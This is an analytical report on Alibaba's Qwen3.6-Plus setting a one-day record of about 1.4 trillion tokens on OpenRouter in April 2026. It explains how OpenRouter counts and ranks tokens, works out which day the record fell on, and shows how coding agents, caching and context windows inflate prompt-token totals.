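# Qwen3.6-Plus and its 1.4 trillion tokens in one day on OpenRouter, April 2026

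## Tokens, OpenRouter and its usage rankings

Qwen3.6-Plus is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It became available for free on April 2, 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Within days, it processed about 1.4 trillion tokens in a single day, which was then the platform's record for one model. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and OpenRouter ranks models by how many tokens they process. Interpreting the figure requires knowing what OpenRouter counts, and the company documented some of its counting rules only after April.

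Qwen is Alibaba's family of models. Alibaba has released many of them with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own machines. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports 5.59 trillion tokens for the open Qwen models on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025. That was second among open models to the 14.37 trillion of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Qwen3.6-Plus's 1.4 trillion tokens in one day equal a quarter of Qwen's thirteen-month total (1.4 ÷ 5.59 = 0.25). The Plus models are a separate, commercial line that Alibaba sells through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model. Alibaba does not appear to have released the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus.

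### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split, so "tokenization" might become two tokens, "token" and "ization". OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens would be roughly a trillion words (1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05). This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rule describes English prose and OpenAI's tokenizers, and much of what developers send is code.

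Prompt tokens are the tokens a program sends to a model in a request. They include the instructions, any files, and the earlier conversation, which the program normally sends again with each request. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly until a task is done, can therefore use very large numbers of prompt tokens. Completion tokens are the tokens the model returns as its answer. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, which the user may never see, as they work towards the answer. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Qwen3.6-Plus has a context window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words by the same rule of thumb.

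OpenRouter's handling of reasoning tokens is slightly inconsistent. Aubakirova and colleagues count them as part of the completion tokens. But on April 2, OpenRouter's *Qwen* page for the free listing of Qwen3.6-Plus showed 37.6 billion prompt tokens, 359 million reasoning tokens and 240 million completion tokens. The completion figure is smaller than the reasoning figure, so it must exclude reasoning tokens, although the caption under it defines completion tokens as "total output length".

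Adding reasoning tokens changes the total only slightly. Prompt and completion tokens for April 2 add up to 37.84 billion, and reasoning tokens raise this to 38.20 billion, or 0.9% more. Around April 6, OpenRouter's *Qwen* page listed 801 billion prompt tokens, 5.09 billion completion tokens and 9.04 billion reasoning tokens, so reasoning tokens add 1.1% (9.04 ÷ 806.09). On both dates, about 98% of the tokens OpenRouter counted for this model were prompt tokens, the text sent to it (37.6 ÷ 38.20 and 801 ÷ 815.13).

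### From a request to a bill

A developer who wants to use OpenRouter opens an account, buys credits and creates an API key, a kind of password for programs. The developer's program sends OpenRouter's API a request containing the key, the prompt and the name of a model, for instance "qwen/qwen3.6-plus:free". OpenRouter forwards the request to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an independent economic study of the platform, explains that when several providers host the same model, as often happens with open weights, OpenRouter can choose between them by price, latency or throughput. If one provider returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next.

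The answer comes back the same way, along with a record of usage. A sample record in OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* lists 194 prompt tokens and 2 completion tokens, for a total of 196. It has separate fields for reasoning tokens and for cached tokens, which are prompt tokens the provider had already processed for an earlier request and could reuse. OpenRouter takes the token counts from the provider, applies the provider's prices and deducts the result from the developer's credits. Providers post prices per million tokens, and these usually differ for prompt and completion tokens. At invented prices of $1 per million prompt tokens and $5 per million completion tokens, a request with 100,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 completion tokens would cost 10.5 cents (10 cents plus half a cent).

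OpenRouter records the time, model and token counts of each request, but by default it does not keep the text. It therefore knows much less about what people do with a model than about how much they use it.

OpenRouter makes its money on credits. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* as of March 26, 2026, a week before Qwen3.6-Plus launched, the company promised to pass on providers' prices without a markup and to charge a fee when customers buy credits. In November 2026 OpenRouter listed that fee as 5.5%, with a minimum of 80 cents, so a developer who bought $100 of credits paid a $5.50 fee. Customers can also use their own key from a provider. OpenRouter then charges 5% of what their requests would normally cost, once they pass a monthly allowance.

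OpenRouter earns these thin margins on a volume that has grown very fast. Fradkin found that the platform's volume rose from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April 2025. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) put it at more than 10 trillion a day, roughly 40 times the April 2025 figure (calculation: 10 ÷ 0.25). *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis from the research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualized revenue at $50 million in March 2026, up from $19 million at the end of 2025. OpenRouter gave the August volume figure when it announced that it was joining the payments company Stripe. Neither company disclosed a price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. On a platform growing this fast, a record for one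 model is less remarkable than it would be in a settled market, and it is likely to be broken soon.

A free variant is an OpenRouter listing with a price of zero and a name ending in ":free". A model can have separate free and paid listings at the same time. In its March 2026 FAQ, OpenRouter warned that free models have low rate limits and are "usually not suitable for production use". The limits apply to requests per day and are higher for accounts that have bought a certain amount of credits. A prompt of half a million tokens counts as one request, the same as a prompt of ten tokens.

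A free request takes nothing from the developer's balance, and OpenRouter earns no fee on it, except indirectly when someone buys credits to get the higher limit. Free and paid tokens count equally in the rankings.

### How the rankings count

OpenRouter's rankings page lists models in order of the tokens they have processed. Around April 8, 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* described the figures as "real usage data from millions of users" but gave no counting rules. On May 26, according to OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026), the company opened a dataset of daily token totals, "matching the data behind the public rankings chart". The dataset's documentation explains how OpenRouter calculates the totals. By September, the rankings page had its own explanation. These written rules are later than the record, but most of them can be traced back to April or before.

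The September 2026 version of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* defines a model's total as the sum of its prompt and completion tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues used the same definition in December 2025, so there is little reason to doubt that it applied in April 2026.

Under the same rules, a day is a calendar day in UTC, which runs from 8 a.m. to 8 a.m. in Beijing. The December 2025 study also used UTC, but for weekly totals. OpenRouter's dataset documentation, *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, applies UTC days to figures going back to January 1, 2025. The dataset therefore covers early April 2026, and anyone with an OpenRouter key can look up what the company now reports for those days. For each day, it gives token totals for the 50 most-used models and one combined total for all the others.

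"This Week" on the leaderboard means the last seven complete days, and the window moves forward daily. Adding two weekly totals read a few days apart would therefore count some days twice.

OpenRouter ranks each variant of a model separately, as its leaderboard of about April 8 showed. "Qwen3.6 Plus (free)" was in first place and "Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)" was in fifth. The preview was an earlier listing that had been free on OpenRouter since March 30. Each listing's total excludes the other's tokens.

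OpenRouter's leaderboard shows either the word "new" or a percentage beside each model. In October 2026 OpenRouter explained the percentage as the change from the previous period of the same length, which could be one, seven or thirty days. In April there was no explanation, and the percentages had no plus or minus signs, but the preview's figures can be used to test whether the same rule applied. About April 3, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* listed the preview at 1.64 trillion tokens for the week, marked "new". *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, gives the same 1.64 trillion for the week from March 30 to April 5, so developers had evidently all but stopped using the preview once its successor was out. About April 8, the leaderboard listed the preview at 1.18 trillion, with "154%" beside it. If that was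 a rise over the previous seven days, the total for those days was 0.46 trillion (calculation: 1.18 ÷ 2.54), and the two windows add up to 1.64 trillion, the preview's whole total. The match is too close to be luck, so OpenRouter was already comparing each seven-day window with the one before it.

The missing signs can make a fall look like growth, however. MiMo V2 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had 1.76 trillion tokens and "60%" on the leaderboard of about April 8. Five days earlier it had 4.79 trillion. A 60% fall implies 4.4 trillion tokens in the previous seven days (1.76 ÷ 0.40), which is consistent with the earlier total, whereas a 60% rise implies only 1.1 trillion.

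Tokenizers differ between developers, so the same paragraph can be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. According to the OpenRouter dataset documentation, the counts come from each provider's own tokenizer rather than a common one, and a token in one provider's row is "not directly comparable" to a token in another's. This is documented for the rankings only from after April, but OpenRouter was already using each model's own tokenizer for the counts in its API responses in January 2026. Tokenizer differences don't affect comparisons of Qwen3.6-Plus from one day to the next, but they alone could account for a lead of a few percent over a model from Anthropic or Google.

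In September 2026, OpenRouter stated that it excludes requests that a user or an app keeps private from its totals. There is no trace of this rule before then. If it already applied in April, the published figure for a model understated its real traffic through the platform by an unknown amount.

OpenRouter changed at least one measure during the year. In April, its rankings page had a chart of market share by developer, measured in tokens. By October, OpenRouter was calculating market share from requests, so a developer whose users send a few very long prompts had a smaller share than under the old method. The April and October market shares are therefore not directly comparable. The ranking of individual models was still based on tokens, and it covered only traffic through OpenRouter, which is part of the world's use of these models.

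## What happened from March 30 to April 5, 2026

Qwen3.6-Plus almost certainly processed the 1.4 trillion tokens on Friday, April 3, 2026 (UTC), the first full day its free variant was available on OpenRouter. Press reports differ on the date. Global Times put the record on Saturday, April 4, and one Chinese report seems to place it on the evening of Thursday, April 2. None of them gives daily token counts, but their figures are enough to work out most of the week.

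### The preview

Alibaba put Qwen3.6 Plus Preview on OpenRouter on Monday, March 30. Wanda wrote in *Qwen 3.6 Available on OpenRouter*, a guide for the software company Apidog, that the free model had no big announcement or waiting list. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)* (2026) recommends it for agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work through a programming task, and notes that the model collects prompts and answers.

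An early copy of that page shows 8.95 billion tokens for the day (8.88 billion prompt tokens plus 70.3 million completion tokens). A copy from about April 2 shows 189 billion tokens for the preview (188 billion prompt plus 1.03 billion completion) (OpenRouter, 2026). Neither copy shows the hour, so both counts may cover only part of a day.

The weekly ranking suggests heavier use than that. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post dated April 1, ranks the preview fifth, with 1.1 trillion tokens for the week. The preview was then two or three days old, so it had averaged 0.37 to 0.55 trillion tokens a day (1.1 ÷ 3 to 1.1 ÷ 2). Developers were therefore already using Qwen3.6 heavily before the record-setting listing existed, and they could switch to that listing by changing the model name in their requests.

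### The release on April 2

Alibaba released the finished Qwen3.6-Plus on the morning of Thursday, April 2, Beijing time. A user named pretext linked to the company's announcement, "Qwen3.6-Plus: Towards real world agents", in a thread titled *Qwen3.6-Plus* on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Nine hours later the thread had 406 points. One commenter, Aurornis, complained that Alibaba offered the model only as a hosted service, unlike the open-weight models that Qwen was known for. Aurornis also objected that Alibaba had compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when version 4.6 was already out.

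Chinese coverage was warmer. *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026), a China News Service report reprinted on the financial site Eastmoney, called Qwen3.6-Plus the strongest programming model made in China. As evidence, it cited the coding ranking on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where the preview was first among Chinese models and made Alibaba the second-placed developer in the world. Qwen3.6-Plus was Alibaba's third new model in a week, after Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media, and the image generator Wan2.7-Image.

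The finished model went live on OpenRouter that evening, according to China News Service, and OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* (2026) confirms the date. OpenRouter described the finished model slightly more modestly than the preview, saying it performed "at the level of" the leading models rather than "at or above" them.

OpenRouter counts tokens by UTC day. If the evening launch in Beijing fell between 6 p.m. and midnight, it was between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. UTC, which left 8 to 14 hours of April 2. The free variant's first full day was Friday, April 3.

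### Dating the record

Eastmoney published the China News Service report at 1:05 p.m. on Sunday, April 5, but the news in it is dated April 4. The report opens with the claim that Qwen3.6-Plus reached first place in OpenRouter's daily ranking one day after its release, with more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a figure it credits to official OpenRouter data. A later passage groups together the model's launch on the evening of April 2, a 711% rise in usage, and the daily count passing 1.4 trillion. Global Times reported on April 7 that the model topped the daily ranking on Saturday, April 4.

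Thursday is very unlikely to have been the record day. If the 711% rise comes from the ranking, the record day was the listing's second day at the earliest, because the first day has no earlier day to compare it with.

Timing is one reason to think the 1.4 trillion tokens were Friday's rather than Saturday's. China News Service dated its report Saturday, April 4, but Saturday in UTC did not end until 8 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. Anyone in China who looked up the daily ranking on Saturday would have seen the count for Friday, the last complete day. Global Times may well be right that Qwen3.6-Plus was in first place on Saturday, but that ranking was based on Friday's tokens. This argument depends on the April 4 date, because a reporter writing on Sunday afternoon could have had Saturday's count.

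As a second check, the weekly total fits Friday as the record day better than Saturday. OpenRouter's ranking for March 30 to April 5 gave the free variant 4.6 trillion tokens, all from April 2 onwards. If Saturday was the record day and usage had risen 711% from Friday, Friday would have had only about 0.17 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the remaining 3 trillion (4.6 − 1.4 − 0.17 = 3.03) would then have to fall on Sunday, which would be about double the record, and nobody reported such a day. If Friday was the record day, the same 3 trillion would be spread over Saturday and Sunday, at about 1.5 trillion each.

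| Day (UTC) | Tokens, free variant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 2 (8 to 14 hours) | about 0.17 trillion | calculation from the 711% rise |
| Friday, April 3 | more than 1.4 trillion | OpenRouter's figure; the date is an inference |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 4 and 5 | about 3 trillion together | calculation from the weekly total |
| Whole week | 4.6 trillion | OpenRouter's weekly ranking |

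So developers used the model about as heavily over the weekend as on Friday. One of the weekend days may even have beaten the record, since "more than 1.4 trillion" is too imprecise to tell. Usage was sustained even if the estimate for Thursday is badly off. With 0.5 trillion tokens on Thursday, the other three days would still have averaged 1.37 trillion ((4.6 − 0.5) ÷ 3). A copy of the OpenRouter listing from about April 6 shows only 806 billion tokens for the day, but the day may have been unfinished rather than usage having halved, since 806 billion is about 13 hours of traffic at the weekend's pace.

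OpenRouter's dataset of daily totals should settle the date and the exact count.

### The 711% rise

China News Service does not say what the 711% rise is measured against. It is probably the change from the day before, as OpenRouter's daily ranking would show it. If so, Friday's count was 8.11 times Thursday's, which would put Thursday's at about 173 billion tokens (1.4 trillion ÷ 8.11), or 185 billion if Friday's was close to 1.5 trillion. This inferred count fits a launch late in the day, and OpenRouter's page for the free variant showed about a fifth of it, 37.8 billion tokens, at some point on April 2.

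On this reading, the 711% rise exaggerates how fast demand grew, because it compares a full day with part of one. Thursday's 173 billion tokens, spread over 8 to 14 hours, average between 12 and 22 billion an hour. Friday's 1.4 trillion, spread over 24 hours, average 58 billion an hour. The hourly rate therefore rose to between 2.7 and 4.7 times Thursday's, compared with about eight times for the daily total.

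Someone may also have compared the new listing with the old preview, whose 189 billion tokens around April 2 are close to 173 billion. But a 711% rise from 189 billion gives 1.53 trillion, which a reporter would presumably have written as "more than 1.5 trillion".

The preview is still the better baseline for judging how much interest in Qwen3.6 grew that week. Friday's 1.4 trillion tokens were roughly two and a half to four times the preview's daily average in its first days (1.4 ÷ 0.55 and 1.4 ÷ 0.37). That is fast growth for a few days, but much less than 711%.

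### OpenRouter's announcement and the earlier record

OpenRouter announced the record on social media. The China News Service report includes a screenshot of the post, with a caption that quotes OpenRouter as calling this the "strongest new-model performance" (最强劲的新模型表现). The body of the report adds "ever" (有史以来) outside the quotation marks, so that word may be the reporter's own.

In another circulating version of the wording, whose origin is less clear, OpenRouter called it the strongest single day of any new model "this year" and said that Qwen3.6-Plus was the first model to process more than one trillion tokens in a day.

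Although "this year" was only three months old, the record was almost certainly also the highest in OpenRouter's history, because the platform had grown so fast. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues reported that all the models on OpenRouter together had processed more than one trillion tokens on each day of the previous week. A single model is therefore very unlikely to have reached 1.4 trillion in a day before 2026.

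Neither version gives the earlier record, and China News Service reports only that Qwen3.6-Plus raised it by a wide margin. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which led the ranking at the start of April, probably held it. Digital Applied reports that MiMo V2 Pro processed 4.65 trillion tokens that week, an average of 0.66 trillion a day. Its best day was at least that high, so the old record was at least 0.66 trillion. If Qwen3.6-Plus was the first model to exceed one trillion in a day, the old record was at most one trillion, and the new one was between 1.4 and 2.1 times as large (1.4 ÷ 1 and 1.4 ÷ 0.66). In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash exceeded the new record, processing 41 trillion tokens in a week, or almost 6 trillion a day, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026).

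Qwen3.6-Plus was free on OpenRouter, so developers paid nothing for the tokens in this record. China News Service didn't mention this. It mistakenly described OpenRouter's ranking as a count of tokens that developers and companies buy with "real gold and silver" (真金白银), and therefore as a guide to a model's true popularity in the market.

The early reports contain little about what developers used the model for. China News Service mentions people who connected it to their "little lobsters", a Chinese nickname for the agent software OpenClaw, and had it produce websites and games from one-sentence requests. One Hacker News commenter wondered what kind of workloads people were running on it.

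### The week's totals

OpenRouter's ranking for the full week was available on April 6. The free variant came first with 4.6 trillion tokens, although it had been out for less than four days. The preview came third with 1.64 trillion. GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026), a news flash from the same day, puts the total for all models at 27 trillion, up 18.9% from the week before.

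Other outlets published the same numbers over the next few days, but their reports provide little independent confirmation. Global Times attributes the 27 trillion figure to "media calculations based on OpenRouter data" and cites the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily for its comparison of Chinese and American models. China Services Info's *Chinese AI models lead global token consumption* gives the same national totals. The totals for the two Qwen listings are more reliable because they come directly from OpenRouter's ranking.

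Together the two listings accounted for 6.24 trillion tokens, or 23% of the week's total (6.24 ÷ 27). The record of 1.4 trillion equals 36% of an average day's traffic that week (27 ÷ 7 = 3.86 trillion; 1.4 ÷ 3.86). The free variant's share of Friday's traffic was probably a little lower, because its own traffic made Friday busier than average. If all the models other than the two Qwen listings were at their daily average of 2.97 trillion ((27 − 6.24) ÷ 7), the free variant had about 32% of Friday's traffic (1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 2.97)).

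Some of this traffic probably moved from other models. A rise of 18.9% to 27 trillion tokens implies a total of 22.7 trillion the week before (27 ÷ 1.189), an increase of 4.3 trillion. The two Qwen listings, neither of which existed the week before, accounted for 6.24 trillion, so traffic to all the other models must have fallen by about 1.9 trillion, or 9%. Developers switching to a free Qwen model would explain the fall, but some developers were also presumably off work for the Easter weekend at the end of the week.

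OpenRouter's numbers cover only its own traffic, but several outlets presented them as worldwide figures. GMT8 Press called the 27 trillion tokens the total for "global AI large models", and Asia Society's *China 5* ran its summary under a heading about Chinese models driving "nearly half the world's AI traffic". That share is 48% of OpenRouter's traffic, or 12.96 trillion of its 27 trillion tokens. Models in China processed an average of 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to a figure from China's National Data Administration cited by Global Times. OpenRouter's total for the whole week was about a fifth of that daily average, and Qwen's one-day record was 1% of it.

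According to GMT8 Press, the reported totals of 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for American models cover only "listed" models, which seems to mean those near the top of the ranking. The comparison therefore leaves out 11 trillion of the week's 27 trillion tokens, presumably including usage of many American models.

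## How coding agents produce very large token counts

A coding agent can use more than two million tokens to fix one bug, and nearly all of them are text it has already sent to the model. Models behind an API don't retain earlier requests, so with every call the agent resends the full history of the job, plus anything new since the last call. About 590,000 jobs of that size would use 1.4 trillion tokens.

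### What an agent sends

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent is a program on the developer's computer, and the model runs on a provider's servers. The agent sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and descriptions of its tools, such as those for reading files and running commands. The model returns a one- or two-line command to read a particular file. The agent reads the file and calls the model again. This second prompt contains the whole first prompt, the model's reply and the file. The model returns an edit, the agent applies it and runs the test, and the third prompt contains the whole second prompt, the edit and the test's output. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message that the job is finished.

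In *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) recorded this kind of traffic from Cline, an open-source coding agent. They altered Cline's code to log the requests it sent through OpenRouter, and gave it tasks that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Cline resends its standing instructions with every request, including rules for the model, examples of tool use, a manual for the connected tools and details of the user's operating system.

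Because the agent sends the full history with every request, a developer can switch models in the middle of a job. When someone moved a half-finished job to Qwen3.6-Plus, the model's first prompt therefore included all the steps another model had handled.

### A task with 40 calls

Let C be the number of tokens in the first prompt and g the number that each call adds to the next one. The prompts then contain C, C + g, C + 2g tokens and so on, up to C + (n − 1)g for the last of n calls. Their sum is:

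**prompt tokens = nC + g · n(n − 1)/2**

The first term counts the starting material, which the agent sends n times. The second term counts the accumulated steps and grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of the server load from agents, describes the same quadratic growth.

For example, a job might take 40 calls, with an input that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per call. The model writes 500 of those 2,000 tokens, and the other 1,500 are files and tool output.

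| Call | Tokens in this prompt | Prompt tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 |
| 20 | 58,000 | 780,000 |
| 30 | 78,000 | 1,470,000 |
| 40 | 98,000 | 2,360,000 |

If a coding agent makes 40 requests during a job, and its prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each request, the job uses 2.36 million prompt tokens (40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 40 × 39 ÷ 2). At 500 output tokens per request, it also uses 20,000 output tokens (40 × 500). The record of 1.4 trillion tokens in one day equals about 588,000 such jobs at 2.38 million tokens each.

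The last prompt has 98,000 tokens and contains all the text the agent sent during the job. The other 2.26 million prompt tokens, or 96%, are repeats. If all the traffic on the record day had been like this, the 1.4 trillion tokens would have contained about 58 billion tokens of distinct text (1.4 trillion × 98,000 ÷ 2.38 million).

The total depends heavily on the number of calls. With 80 calls, the same job would use 7.92 million prompt tokens, more than three times as many. Ding and colleagues found that models typically requested one tool at a time, although they could have requested several. If the model in the example requested two files or commands per call, the agent could do the same work in 20 calls, with the prompt growing by 4,000 tokens each time. The total would then fall by about half, to 1.16 million (20 × 20,000 + 4,000 × 20 × 19 ÷ 2).

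Failed jobs also add to the token count, and a ranking by tokens doesn't separate them from useful work. Ding and colleagues saw some models get stuck on complex tasks and run up large bills without finishing.

### How the example compares with real traffic

About 98% of the traffic to Qwen3.6-Plus was input, the kind of imbalance that the formula predicts. The figures on OpenRouter's page for the free variant on April 2 work out to 157 prompt tokens for every completion token (37.6 ÷ 0.24). A copy of the OpenRouter page that another website stored on April 6 gives the same ratio (801 ÷ 5.09), although the volume had grown about twentyfold.

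The record fell between these dates, so its split was probably similar. That would make the 1.4 trillion tokens roughly 1.39 trillion prompt tokens and 9 billion completion tokens (1.4 trillion ÷ 158 = 8.9 billion). If the proportions from the two dates held, reasoning tokens would add about 13 to 16 billion.

Input made up an even larger share of the preview's traffic, about 99%. A copy of its OpenRouter page from about April 1 shows 605 billion prompt tokens, 2.84 billion completion tokens and 2.67 billion reasoning tokens. The finished model produced about two and a half times as many reasoning tokens per prompt token as the preview (9.04 ÷ 801 on April 6, against 2.67 ÷ 605). Either Alibaba had changed the model or people were using it for different things.

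Chatbot conversations usually have more output than input. Ding and colleagues cite an average of 69.5 tokens per prompt and 214.5 per answer in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But a program that summarizes long reports or sorts documents into categories also sends a lot of text and gets little back, so a high share of input does not prove that the tokens came from agents.

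Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average completion grew from 150 to 400. They attribute most of the growth in prompts to programming, where requests often exceed the 20,000 tokens that the example starts with. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.

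Those programming figures are less exact than the token counts. OpenRouter's classifier runs on a sample of about 0.25% of requests and reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In requests from an agent like Cline, those characters are standing instructions, so the label may depend more on the tool than on the task. If someone uses a coding agent to plan a holiday, the classifier could label the request as programming.

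Two papers from 2026 measure coding agents at work. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* is a case study of a company that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, first with Anthropic's Opus model and then with a self-hosted GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* analyzes nearly a billion tokens from software agents to estimate their energy use. In the table, output includes reasoning tokens, and the ratios are calculated from the published figures.

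| Traffic | Prompt tokens per output token |
|---|---|
| OpenRouter, median model, February to May 2025 (Ding and colleagues) | 9 |
| OpenRouter, average request, late 2025 (Aubakirova and colleagues) | about 15 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, free variant, April 6 | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, free variant, April 2 | 63 |
| The 40-call example | 118 |
| Claude Code with GLM (*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*) | 178 |
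| Software agents (*Re-Reading Is Not Free*) | 277 |
| Claude Code with Opus (*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*) | 758 |

The free variant's ratio is about four times OpenRouter's 2025 average but well below the ratios for pure coding agents. The most likely explanation is that people used it for simpler tasks as well as for agents. Jobs with fewer calls, or a model that reasons at length, would also lower the ratio.

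The example's other assumptions are reasonable too. The company's Opus requests averaged about 630 output tokens (20.2 million ÷ (15.31 billion ÷ 480,000)), close to the 500 in the example. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster tokenizers, includes data from 20,230 calls by coding agents working without supervision. The median call added 3,800 characters, or about 950 tokens at four characters per token. If each call added 950 tokens instead of 2,000, the 40-call job would use 1.54 million prompt tokens. The average call probably adds more than the median, though, because agents sometimes read very long files.

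The figure of 588,000 is only an illustration, because jobs vary so much. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the average task took between 49,000 and 877,000 tokens, depending on the model. These were mostly small errands, such as finding the nearest pizza shop or summarizing a news article. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* gives medians between 166,000 tokens for miscellaneous jobs and 835,000 for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The refactoring figure comes from only seven jobs. At those medians, 1.4 trillion tokens would be between 1.7 million and 8.4 million jobs. The number of people is even harder to estimate, because one person can run many agents.

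### The million-token window

A larger context window lets a long job continue without cuts to its context, but it doesn't add tokens to a short one. Many competing models had windows of about 200,000 tokens, including GLM 5 Turbo and MiniMax M2.7, which led OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026), a May ranking for one popular agent.

At the example's rate of growth, an agent would fill a 200,000-token window after about 90 calls and 10 million prompt tokens. It would fill a one-million-token window after about 490 calls and 250 million prompt tokens. A window five times as large therefore lets a single session use about 25 times as many tokens. At 250 million tokens each, only about 5,600 sessions would match the record of 1.4 trillion.

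Few sessions can have filled the context window, because agents often shorten the history first, by summarizing it or dropping old tool output. Alibaba did this in some of its own tests of Qwen3.6-Plus, according to the model's announcement. In one search test with a window of about 256,000 tokens, it removed at least 49,152 tokens of tool output whenever the prompt exceeded 208,896 tokens. It ran the main coding tests with a window of 200,000 tokens.

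Some developers use very long prompts when they can. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, the average request to Opus had about 480,000 prompt tokens, more than twice the capacity of a 200,000-token window. Ten calls of that size would use 4.8 million tokens, twice the total for the 40-call job.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

Alibaba also introduced an option called "preserve_thinking", which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. When it is off, as it is by default, the model discards only the reasoning from before the user's latest message. The option therefore affects conversations in which the user keeps sending messages, but not a job like the example, where the user gives one instruction and the agent does the rest.

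Suppose the user sends a message before each of the 40 calls and the model produces about 900 tokens of reasoning per call, based on the ratio of reasoning to answers in the April 6 figures (500 × 9.04 ÷ 5.09). With the option on, each prompt grows by 2,900 tokens instead of 2,000, and the total rises by 30%, to 3.06 million.

Alibaba claimed in its announcement that the option often reduces total token use because the model doesn't have to work things out again, but it gave no measurements. In this example, the reasoning is only 36,000 tokens (40 × 900), so producing less of it could not make up for 700,000 extra prompt tokens. To use fewer tokens overall, the job would have to take 34 calls instead of 40, which is possible if the model stops repeating steps it has forgotten. But the option was new and off by default, so it probably had little effect on the record either way.

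### Caching reduces the cost but not the count

Prompt caching lets providers avoid most of the repeated work when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. An agent's prompts are ideal for this because each normally starts with the entire previous prompt.

In the 40-call example, 96% of the prompt tokens are repeats. Actual cache rates are close to that. The rate is 94.2% in *TokTier*'s coding-agent data. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), which ran teams of coding agents, reports that 94.1% of input tokens came from the cache. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found rates of up to 99% for Claude Code.

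Caching makes repeated input much cheaper. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts because providers price new input, cached input and output separately. The company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* got 99.3% of its Opus input from the cache, which cut its bill by 88.6% compared with paying the normal input price. For Alibaba's Qwen models, OpenRouter's *The Cheapest Token Is a Cached One* lists cache reads at one tenth of the normal rate and cache writes at 1.25 times the normal rate. At those rates, perfect caching would cut the input cost of the 40-call job by 85% (1 − (98,000 × 1.25 + 2,262,000 × 0.1) ÷ 2,360,000).

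Caching does not change the token count. Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* (2025) gives the example of a request with 3,019 prompt tokens, 2,048 of them cached, and 104 completion tokens. Alibaba reports a total of 3,123, which includes the cached tokens. Since OpenRouter ranks models by prompt plus completion tokens, this request would add all 3,123 tokens to the ranking. Alibaba wrote the page for earlier Qwen models, a year before the record, but nothing suggests that it counted tokens differently in early April 2026.

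Token counts are much smaller when they leave out cached text. Anthropic's own API excludes it from the input token field, according to OpenRouter's documentation. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, that field and the output together made up only 0.38% of all tokens. If Qwen's traffic had the same composition, counting only those tokens would reduce the 1.4 trillion to about 5 billion. OpenRouter's record is therefore comparable with a company's own usage figures only if both include cached tokens.

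It is unclear how much of the free traffic Alibaba served from a cache. Its 2025 documentation describes caching as automatic, but OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* lists Alibaba among the providers that require developers to turn on caching for each message. Developers had no financial reason to turn it on for a free model, although it could have made answers faster. The token count is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the record took.

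Caching may push token counts up over time. It works only if the beginning of a prompt stays the same. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a provider that has stored "ABCD" may be able to reuse part of it for "ABE" but not for "BCD". An agent that deletes an old file from the middle of its history therefore loses the cache for everything after that point. On a paid model, it can be cheaper to keep the file and resend it at a tenth of the price, which increases the token count.

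### The applications behind the traffic

OpenRouter also ranks the applications that send it requests, but only those that choose to identify themselves. The rankings from early April cover all models, so they don't show how much each application sent to Qwen.

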